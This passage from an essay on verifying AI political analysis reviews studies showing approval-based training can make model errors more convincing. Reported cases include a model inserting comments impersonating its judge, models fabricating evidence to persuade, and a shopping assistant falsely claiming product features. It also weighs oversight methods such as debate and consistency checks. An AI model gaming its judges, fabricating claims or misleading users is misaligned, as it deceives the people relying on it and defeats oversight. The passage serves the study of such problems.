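- Researchers seldom publish their full conversations with the model, which may contain hints from the people involved.
- Researchers seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved without AI.

Mossel wants developers and researchers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the complete conversations.

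He asks for more than is needed to refute a claim of skill. One of his own examples is a 2023 report that an AI system had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Specialists later examined the predicted structures and showed that many of them were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. In mathematics, models have since solved problems that had been unsolved for decades, so there was no published solution to copy. A forecasting contest can also refute a claim of skill without access to the training data.

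His objections are more serious for political analysis. If someone says that a model understands the causes of wars better than any historian, it is hard to name an observation that would count against the claim. When historians disagree with the model, its admirer can reply that they aren't clever enough to see that it is right. Selection matters too, because people share the analyses that astonished them and forget the rest. Few of them ask what a good analyst could have written given the same time and documents.

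### Is checking easier than discovering?

Still, people can often recognise an answer they couldn't have found. Few people could quickly work out which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. In one of Goldman's examples, the owner of a broken air conditioner may not know how to fix it, but can feel whether the room gets cooler after a repair. Levy concedes that choosing between two experts' answers may take less expertise than answering the question from scratch, because the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about.

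A weaker judge can recognise a correct answer when it leads to something the judge can test. This is true of formal proofs, many computer programs, repairs, and some parts of political analysis. For example, a model might search ten thousand pages of budget documents and find the one table showing that the army has gone unpaid. An official who could never have read all those pages can read that table in a minute.

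It fails when checking a claim requires the same knowledge as making it. To check the sentence about the army, the official would have to study past embargoes and this army, which is the research they wanted the model to do.

Checking is also better at exposing bad answers than at confirming good ones. One invented statute is enough to discredit a legal argument, but finding none doesn't show that the argument is right. Similarly, the official can check every fact in the memo without learning that it left out the neighbouring country that would buy the oil.

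Recommendations are the hardest to check because they compare one option with all the others. The official may be able to confirm that an embargo is legal, that the allies would support it and that similar embargoes have worked before. But to confirm it is the best choice, the official would have to compare it with every alternative, including those neither the official nor the model has thought of.

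## Does training on approval make mistakes harder to see?

Developers face the same problem as the official when they train a model to write political analysis. They rely mostly on raters, who can't always tell a right answer from a wrong one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers the raters approve of.

### How a blind spot becomes a reward

Training on approval usually starts with people grading or comparing a model's answers. Having them rate every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The first model then writes several answers to each question, and the reward model scores them. Training adjusts the first model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats.

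Mistakes that the rater notices get low scores and become rarer. But if a wrong answer looks as good to the rater as a right one, both get the same score, and training doesn't favor the right one. If convincing wrong answers are also easier to produce, the model will produce more of them, even if nobody intends this and the model has no wish to deceive.

A model can become more accurate while its mistakes become harder to see. Suppose it makes 40 mistakes in 100 answers, 20 obvious ones that raters always catch and 20 subtle ones that they always miss. Training replaces the 20 obvious mistakes with 10 right answers and 10 subtle mistakes. The model now gets 70 answers right instead of 60, but raters who used to catch half of its mistakes now catch none.

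### Human judges with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training just described. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

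The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

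| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The evaluators spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the others, or slightly longer, so they weren't trying less hard. After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set.

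In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the model saw only the beginning of each passage during training, which was too little to determine the answer in nearly nine in ten cases. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. When the reviewers gave both models the whole passage and switched to a newer model, training on approval raised accuracy to more than 70 per cent.

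The reviewers reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. Still, the review removes much of the reason to think that ordinary training has effects this large. It also suggests that approval is a useful reward when the judge has the information needed to recognise a right answer. But many political questions resemble the faulty version of the experiment, in which the reward model lacked the passage. Neither the rater nor the model has a passage to consult on whether lost oil revenue will turn an army against the ruling party.

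### Later experiments

The effect has also appeared in newer models without those bugs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard math problems as a baseline for their study of debate. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged the answers without seeing the correct ones.

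Accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model began to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

So training on approval helped at first and did harm later. The researchers could see the turning point because they had the correct answers. Developers training a model to write policy advice don't have correct answers, so they might continue well past that point.

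In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 21 per cent of cases before training and 85 per cent afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the figures were 12 and 68 per cent.

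The model's internal probabilities suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the products, but its claims to customers depended much less on those probabilities. The models were small, and customers might give more useful ratings after seeing the product than after reading only the sales pitch. But people who receive political advice may never find out whether it was good.

Some effects of training on approval are easy to notice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Users would be less likely to complain about a model that had become better at defending wrong explanations of a war.

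### A model that marks its own work

Developers increasingly use models as judges, and sometimes a model judges its own output. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the model favour answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

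Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Most of the gap between the two, about 51 points, existed before training, when 21 per cent of answers were right. Training added about 23 points. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap did not widen, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the increase.

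Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. Zhou used a panel of three models from different families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which accepted an answer only if all three did. Training raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 44 per cent to 65 per cent on average, and to 55 per cent in the most favourable run. We expect a panel to help less than its size suggests, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

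Using the panel's approval as the reward made mistakes harder to catch, because the model learned to write ones that satisfied several judges at once. After this training, the panel accepted 73 per cent of wrong answers, and a larger model that had played no part in training accepted 85 per cent, up from 56.

### What the gap is made of

The gap between approval and accuracy follows from three numbers. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the judge's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge passes most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

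Pass rate = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting accuracy, a, leaves:

Gap = (1 − a)f − a × r

The gap is therefore the share of wrong answers times the false acceptance rate, minus the share of right answers times the false rejection rate. In one of Zhou's runs, accuracy after training was about 20 per cent. The judge accepted 90.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected about 3.5 per cent of right ones:

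Gap = 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035 = 0.72

Even if the judge accepts everything, the gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves room for a gap of at most 10 points. Zhou's results fit this limit:

| What the model did | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 | 74 |
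| The same with a larger model | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| Harder school mathematics, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| Factual questions with common misconceptions | 89% | 11 | −4 |

The largest gaps came from models that Zhou had deliberately handicapped by making them answer in a fixed format without first working through the problem. Developers wouldn't normally do this, and it kept accuracy low, which left many mistakes for the judge to miss. The models were also small, and the main experiments used school mathematics. When Zhou repeated the procedure with a model from Google's Gemma family, the gap between approval and accuracy widened in only three of five runs.

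But the gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the third row of the table, the judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers after training. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers. Someone using that model would rarely get a wrong answer, but would get little help from the judge in spotting one.

### Answering before judging

In Zhou's tests on school mathematics, a judge told to recalculate the answer and reject the one shown if unsure still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. The judge could see the shown answer while it worked, so the improvement came from committing to its own answer first.

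If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, a wrong answer gets through only when the judge has made the same mistake. As long as the judge works independently, its false acceptance rate can't be higher than its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent on these problems. The remedy also worked during training, where a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model stopped learning to fool the judge, though it didn't become noticeably more accurate.

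Conditions were ideal for the remedy because the judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems itself, whereas the handicapped model it was judging solved about 20 per cent. Officials who consult a model because it knows more than they do are in the opposite position. On a set of programming problems, Zhou let judges pick their favourite from 16 attempts. Committing first reduced the gap for a larger judge from 38 to 23 points, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

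Suppose an official uses this method to judge a model's answer on whether an embargo will turn the army against the ruling party, and is right about such questions 55 per cent of the time. In effect, the method tests whether the model agrees with the official. There are only two possible answers, so they agree whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the official will accept 45 per cent of the model's wrong answers and reject 45 per cent of its right ones.

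The remedy also works only when answers can be checked for agreement. This is easy with sums, but two good explanations of why a government fell may overlap only partly. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

### What spreads to new questions

A rater's mistakes matter more if the model repeats them on questions that weren't in its training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with small models. The models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and in many of the runs a model judge supplied the rewards.

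When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the trained model mostly memorised it for that question, and only about 9 per cent of the effect carried over to new questions. This is more encouraging than Zhou's result, in which models fooled the judge on problems they hadn't trained on. The tasks may explain the difference, since a method of making bad arithmetic look tidy can work on any sum, while a wrong capital city applies to only one question.

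A judge's attitude to a whole type of question spread much further. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model trained by that judge then refused to name 98 per cent of the other former capitals it could name before. It could still give the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94 per cent of the refused capitals right. The problem didn't show up in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate, and a majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it. Preferences about form spread too. In all eight runs where the reward favoured long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions.

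If political analysis works the same way, raters who wrongly approve one explanation of one coup may do little damage. The larger risk is that raters make the same mistake repeatedly, such as marking down every answer that says the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, or preferring simple explanations with a single cause. A few such ratings could change how a model writes about a whole class of conflicts.

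### Rewarded only for persuading

The problem is most direct when developers train a model to change minds and measure nothing else. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did this in October in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when the prosecutor made something up.

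The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting. When the juror started out sceptical, training increased that rise from 49 to 86 points for one model and from 37 to 86 for another. The number of different dishonest or coercive tactics per trial grew by more than 25 per cent, and invented claims went from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims when the researchers had them play an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

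Honest tactics such as logical argument also worked, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that claims they had made up weren't in the evidence, so they weren't simply lying.

The researchers then tried several remedies:

- Telling the model which tactics were acceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued.
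- Teaching it to recognise fabrications gave it almost perfect detection and hardly changed its behaviour.
- Deducting reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic, along with the guidance, cut such tactics by more than half.
- Adding examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model to the guidance and penalties cut them by 72 per cent for one model and 61 per cent for the other.

The drawback of the penalties was that the models gained much less persuasive power. The penalties also reduced coercion more than distortion. They worked because a judge could compare each claim with a complete list of the evidence, which no judge has for the sanctions memo. A penalty could still deter invented oil figures, but a judge can't penalise a false theory of military loyalty without recognising that it's false.

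Competition may push developers towards rewards like this. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win votes in simulated elections. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The voters were simulated, and the juror in the Old Bailey trials was a model, so neither experiment shows how much fabrication would help win over real voters or jurors.

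### When nobody knows the accuracy

In each of the main experiments, the researchers had correct answers or a complete list of evidence to check against. With political and strategic analysis, developers often see only the pass rate, and they can't tell from that whether a model is improving.

Suppose raters approve 80 per cent of a model's explanations of political events, and 90 per cent after further training. They wrongly reject 5 per cent of the right explanations throughout. The formula allows very different histories:

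| | Right explanations | Wrong explanations accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 74% | 80% |
| After training, if the model became more accurate | 77% | 74% | 90% |
| After training, if its mistakes became more convincing | 30% | 88% | 90% |

Hiring more raters would measure approval more precisely but wouldn't show which history was true. Using model judges adds another problem, because they already tend to rate machine-written prose more highly.

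An answer key written by experts would help only as far as the experts were right. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that kept rewriting the instructions for AI tools to raise their scores. Some of these tools reviewed documents for legal compliance. When one reference answer was wrong, the system deleted correct compliance rules so that the tool's output would match that answer. Lawyers can find such an error by looking up the rule, but historians who disagree about the causes of a war have no such reference to check.

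Vague answers are another way to win approval without being right. Liang and colleagues tested several models on political prompts and found that the models' most common evasion was vague wording, such as "many experts say". Raters would struggle to mark such wording as false, so training on their approval may do little to discourage it.

None of this shows that training has made today's models worse at political analysis. Developers also reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, and some of what models learn from this may carry over to politics. The best forecasting systems roughly match top human forecasters, which they couldn't do if training had taught the underlying models only to sound right.

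Training on approval probably affects some sentences of the memo differently from others. It should make the oil figure more accurate, because raters can check it, but it may make the sentence about the army more convincing without making it more likely to be true.

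## Which methods can check claims beyond the checker's own competence?

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they couldn't do or check unaided. They replace a question the checker can't answer, such as whether lost oil revenue will turn an army against the ruling party, with one the checker can answer. The methods differ in how much we can infer about the harder question from the answer to the easier one.

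### Consistency checks

An official who can't tell whether a model's individual forecasts are right may still be able to show that some must be wrong because they contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for such contradictions in models that may be more capable than any human evaluator. The researchers found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that moved both up and down over time, although a record can only improve.

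Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the coming year:

- A, the army overthrows the government: 20 per cent
- B, a popular uprising overthrows it: 15 per cent
- A or B: 45 per cent

The probability of "A or B" can't be higher than 20 + 15 = 35 per cent. It can't be lower than 20 per cent, because "A or B" happens whenever A does. At least one of the three numbers is therefore wrong, and the official can tell this without waiting a year.

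A trader could make money from the mistake. Suppose the model will buy or sell a bet that pays £100, at £1 for each percentage point of its forecast. The trader buys the bets on A and B for a total of £35 and sells the model a bet on "A or B" for £45. If either event happens, the trader collects at least £100 and pays out £100. If neither happens, none of the bets pays out. The trader makes at least £10 either way.

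*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a guaranteed profit of this kind to measure inconsistency. Its imaginary market adjusts prices as the trader buys. For an event and its opposite, to which the forecaster gives probabilities a and b, the profit works out as:

Guaranteed profit = −2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The forecaster fails the check if the result is 0.01 or more. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100 per cent. Answers of 52 and 52 per cent give 0.002 and pass, while answers of 99 and 5 per cent give 0.016 and fail, although both pairs add up to 104 per cent.

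Passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy. Probabilities of 2, 1.5 and 3.5 per cent for the three events above would pass, and so would 40, 30 and 70 per cent, but the two sets can't both be good forecasts for the same government. A model with a false theory of why governments fall can apply it consistently to every question. The foxes in Tetlock's scenario experiment were no more accurate than the hedgehogs once they had made their numbers add up. Developers could also train a model to avoid contradictions, which might only hide flaws in its reasoning.

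The official can check advice the same way. If the model recommends an embargo to someone who seems to favour sanctions, but advises against it when the same person seems doubtful, at least one of the recommendations is bad, though the check doesn't show which.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed making AI systems look for one another's mistakes. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question and take turns criticising each other. A person or a weaker model then picks the winner, and developers can use that verdict as a reward in training. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis the method depends on, that the honest side should have an advantage if refuting a false claim is easier than defending it.

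In a debate about the sanctions memo, one model might say that the army will turn on the party because the party buys its loyalty with oil money. The other might reply that the army has its own income from gold mines, and cite a page of the budget. The official, who knows nothing about this army, can read that page to check the reply.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in early experiments, short debates about a text didn't make judges more accurate. Later experiments had better results when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer instead,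 judges became less accurate as the adviser became stronger.

The same year, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Most political questions are like this, because neither side has a hidden document that contains the answer.

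Two newer experiments used human judges:

| Subject and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims about COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Disputed claims about COVID-19, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known technologies, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known technologies, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the COVID-19 experiment, which used GPT-4o as debater and adviser and recruited 68 people as judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about the disease. Much of the harm from the single adviser came when it argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started out right. Only 49 per cent of these judges' verdicts were still correct afterwards. Judges were also better calibrated after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335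 after a single adviser. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges' accuracy improved more after debate here, but it started unusually low. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so the final accuracy figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The debates probably helped, but we can't be confident that judges did better than chance after debate.

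Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when Carro and colleagues had groups of judges decide by vote, with more weight for confident members. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also gave some indication of whether a judge was right. About 61 per cent of all individual verdicts were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those given with at least 75 per cent confidence.

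The comparison with a single adviser overstates the advantage of debate, though. In both experiments the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, but people usually consult a model because they expect it to be right more often than that. An official who accepted every answer from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time would be right more often than the judges in either experiment.

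Developers who want to train on millions of debates would need models to judge them, and the models tested had mixed results. After reading the debates about technologies, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, which could be chance, and a small Gemma model fell from 72 to 48.

### Does debate favour the truth?

Good rhetoric can also win a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that a side's presentation style alone shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right. Speaking order also mattered. Arguing for the right answer may be even less of an advantage in one-sided advice. Jones and colleagues found that it helped advisers only when the people they were advising had started out very confident.

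Theorists have designed debates that discourage lying, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that honesty is the best strategy under its rules. If a claim is false, an honest opponent can almost always lead the judge to a smaller false claim within the argument. But this helps only if the judge can recognise the error. In the case of the army's loyalty, the smaller claim might be that these officers care more about pay than about ideology, which the official is no better able to judge than the original claim.

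Debate may also favour an answer that is easy to defend over one that is right. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to predict the next word in a document. It may rely on patterns it can't explain, and a less likely word may be easier for it to defend. Political analysts could have the same problem if they can tell from long experience that a government is in trouble but can't say why.

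Recchia and colleagues also point out that few studies check whether judges who reject a wrong answer have found its actual flaw. A judge who rejects the sanctions memo because it sounds too confident may be right this time, but that reason won't help them spot a false memo written more modestly.

Models can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses during training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a critic arguing against its solutions, the weaker judge stayed reliable for much longer than without the critic. Accuracy peaked about two points higher and didn't collapse afterwards. But in early trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which they say can prevent it from explaining a good objection properly.

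*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped a weak model judge only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, but an extra round of debate offset this.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but an expert may still be able to rule out answers from their own field. For example, a cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

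One method uses multiple-choice questions with K options and one right answer. For each question, the researchers pick an option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. The specialist usually says no, and the researchers then check whether the AI chose the rejected option.

If the AI is right, it can't have chosen the rejected option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have rejected any of them. The specialist therefore catches one in every K − 1 of the AI's mistakes. If q is the share of rejected options that the AI avoided:

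Accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the rejected option 90 per cent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 per cent. An AI that guesses at random would avoid it 75 per cent of the time, for which the formula gives 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

Each rejection provides less information than a full answer, so researchers need more of them. Yin and colleagues calculate that matching the precision of n full answers takes (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) × n rejections, where K is the number of options. If the AI's accuracy is 70 per cent, matching 100 full answers takes 386 rejections with four options and 1,243 with ten.

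The formula also multiplies the effect of the specialists' mistakes. With four options, errors that lower q by one point lower the estimated accuracy by three. The method measures how often the AI is right overall but doesn't show which of its answers are right.

Medical diagnosis suits this method better than politics, because a patient's symptoms often have a single cause. A government may fall because of a combination of unpaid soldiers, a bad harvest and a disputed election. An economist, a soldier and a lawyer could each truthfully say that their own field didn't provide the answer, although each provided part of it. Specialists who resemble Tetlock's hedgehogs might never rule out their own field.

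### What judges already believe about the AI

People who judge an AI system seldom start with an open mind about it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants truthfully that a model was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. The questions were on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about them.

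In the first study, 192 people questioned the model before giving their final answers. They were right 71 per cent of the time, less often than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. Half of them only questioned the model, and were right 69 per cent of the time. The other half first read the model's arguments for both options, much like the two-sided explanations in the study of exam questions, and were right 73 per cent of the time. The overall difference between the two groups could be chance, but the two-sided arguments helped when the model was wrong.

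In the second study, 106 freelancers saw a newer model's answer to each question, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people who found support for any part of an answer became more confident in all of it, as an official might after confirming the oil figure.

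Half of the freelancers also received a model-written list of things to look up, but the list didn't make them more accurate. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40 per cent were likely to help.

Both groups of freelancers were right 73 to 74 per cent of the time. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than all 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to show that working without an AI answer is better.

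Even if the two approaches are equally accurate, independent research has an advantage, because agreement between separate sources is stronger evidence. If the researchers' mistakes were independent of the model's, an answer both gave would be right about 89 per cent of the time on these two-option questions. The actual figure would be lower, since some questions are hard for both, and lower still if the researcher had already read the model's answer. Officials who want to check a memo should do their research before reading it. The commit-first remedy for model judges relies on the same principle.

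Using a model more may not correct people's mistaken beliefs about it. Jones and colleagues gave some participants advice from a model that was always wrong. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed this model 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a model that was always right. Without this feedback, they followed the model that was always wrong 48 per cent of the time. People who use a model for political analysis will mostly not get such feedback.

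### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers still disagree about free will, but they can often agree that a particular argument about it fails. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to questions with no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for settling them. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Models wrote about half the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and Emery Cooper supplied nearly two-thirds of those.

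Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several measures. Centrality is how much the point under attack matters to the text, and strength is how successful the attack is. Raters also score correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and overall quality.

One text in the dataset recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from voting tactically. A critique gives the example of a voter who slightly prefers A to B and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think about tactics. Four raters scored this critique between 0.55 and 0.94 for strength but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, because approval voting has other advantages. They could agree on this without agreeing about which voting system is best.

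Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement with a weighted average of the differences between two sets of scores, so 0 would mean perfect agreement. They compared Cooper's first ratings with those of three other people, and with GPT-5's ratings of the same critiques:

| Other rater | Critiques | Rater's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
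| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was the best of the models tested but agreed with Cooper less than the other human raters did. It was better at choosing between two critiques of the same text, with a weighted error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random choice. More capable models generally did better. These models date from 2025, so current ones may have closed the gap with the raters.

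Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers suspect that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to questions like these. If so, that is some evidence against treating skill at proofs as a sign of good political judgement.

The raters also spent seven to eight hours discussing their scores for 52 critiques. Nearly all their large disagreements shrank, and most had come from reading a text differently. This is encouraging, but the raters worked on the project together and may share assumptions that another group would reject. Critiques that rely on intuitions were a difficulty, because people tend to share those intuitions if they already agree about the conclusion.

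A critic of the sanctions memo might object that a neighbouring country would buy the oil. Raters could agree that this is central to the case for an embargo and that the memo doesn't answer it. Even an official who can't predict what the neighbour will do would then have good reason to trust the memo less. But a memo that survives every objection may still be wrong, because raters can score only the objections somebody has thought of.

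### Turning an essay into predictions

Another way to test an analysis is to work out what it predicts. Suppose a model writes this invented passage in December 2026:

"An embargo will squeeze the treasury within months. Unpaid soldiers will begin to desert, and the ruling party will probably split. The government depends on fear, so the allies should hold firm until it falls."

The official rewrites each prediction with a date, a threshold and a source, and asks the model for a probability:

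| Passage | Scoreable version, if the embargo starts by 1 January 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "squeeze the treasury within months" | Published oil revenue for January to June 2027 is at least 30 per cent lower than a year earlier | 85% |
| "soldiers will begin to desert" | By 30 September 2027, two named news agencies each report that at least 100 soldiers have deserted | 60% |
| "the ruling party will probably split" | By 31 December 2027, at least five of the 40 members of the party's central committee have left the party | 65% |

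The translation takes judgement. "Within months" could mean three months or eleven, and a sympathetic official could count ten deserters as a success. It would be safer for two people to write the questions separately, compare their versions and settle the wording before the outcome is known.

Several claims remain unchecked. "Unpaid" implies that the soldiers will desert because they haven't been paid, but counting deserters won't show why they left. "The government rests on fear" is too vague to test unless the model's answer includes what would be different if the government rested on something else. "The allies should hold firm" is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

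The predictions can still provide some evidence about the causal theory if a rival theory predicts something different. Suppose the official also has a memo arguing that sanctions would fail, and it gives a 20 per cent chance of the desertions. If the official starts out thinking the two memos equally likely to be right, then after the desertions:

Probability of the first memo = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 per cent

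If there are no desertions, it falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33 per cent. The prediction that oil revenue will fall wouldn't help if it appeared in both memos. The soldiers might also desert because a border war had started, so even the prediction that separates the memos can't show that the first memo's explanation is right. Researchers can rerun events to isolate a cause in a game such as Freeciv, but not in the official's hostile country.

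Three predictions are also too few to show how good the analyst is, since it takes hundreds to separate skill from luck. A human expert might need a career to make that many, but a model could write similar memos on a hundred countries in a day, and the official's staff could extract several predictions from each. After a year, they would know much more about whether the model's analysis, and not just its answers to ready-made forecasting questions, leads to accurate predictions.

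### Which claims each method reaches

The methods can be compared by what they could tell the official about the four sentences in the original sanctions memo:

| Method | Oil's share of revenue | Why the army will turn | The government's fall within two years | Impose the embargo now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Expose conflicting figures | Expose conflicting explanations | Expose impossible sets of probabilities | Expose advice that changes with the wording |
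| Debate | Can point to a source | Can reveal weak evidence | Can reveal neglected obstacles | Can raise other options |
| Divided supervision | Works if the options are listed | Works only if there is a single cause | Little help | Little help |
| Rated arguments | Not needed | Show which objections are serious | Show which objections are serious | Show which objections are serious |
| Dated predictions | Not needed | Give indirect evidence, if rival theories differ | Give a score after the date | Test only the forecasts behind the advice |

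The oil figure and the forecast can each be tested directly in at least one way. The official can combine several weak tests of the sentence about the army by asking for the opposite case, having specialists rate the objections, and writing down in advance what each theory predicts. If the sentence fails, the official has reason to doubt it. If it passes, it may still be false, but the official has a better reason to take it seriously than how well it is written.
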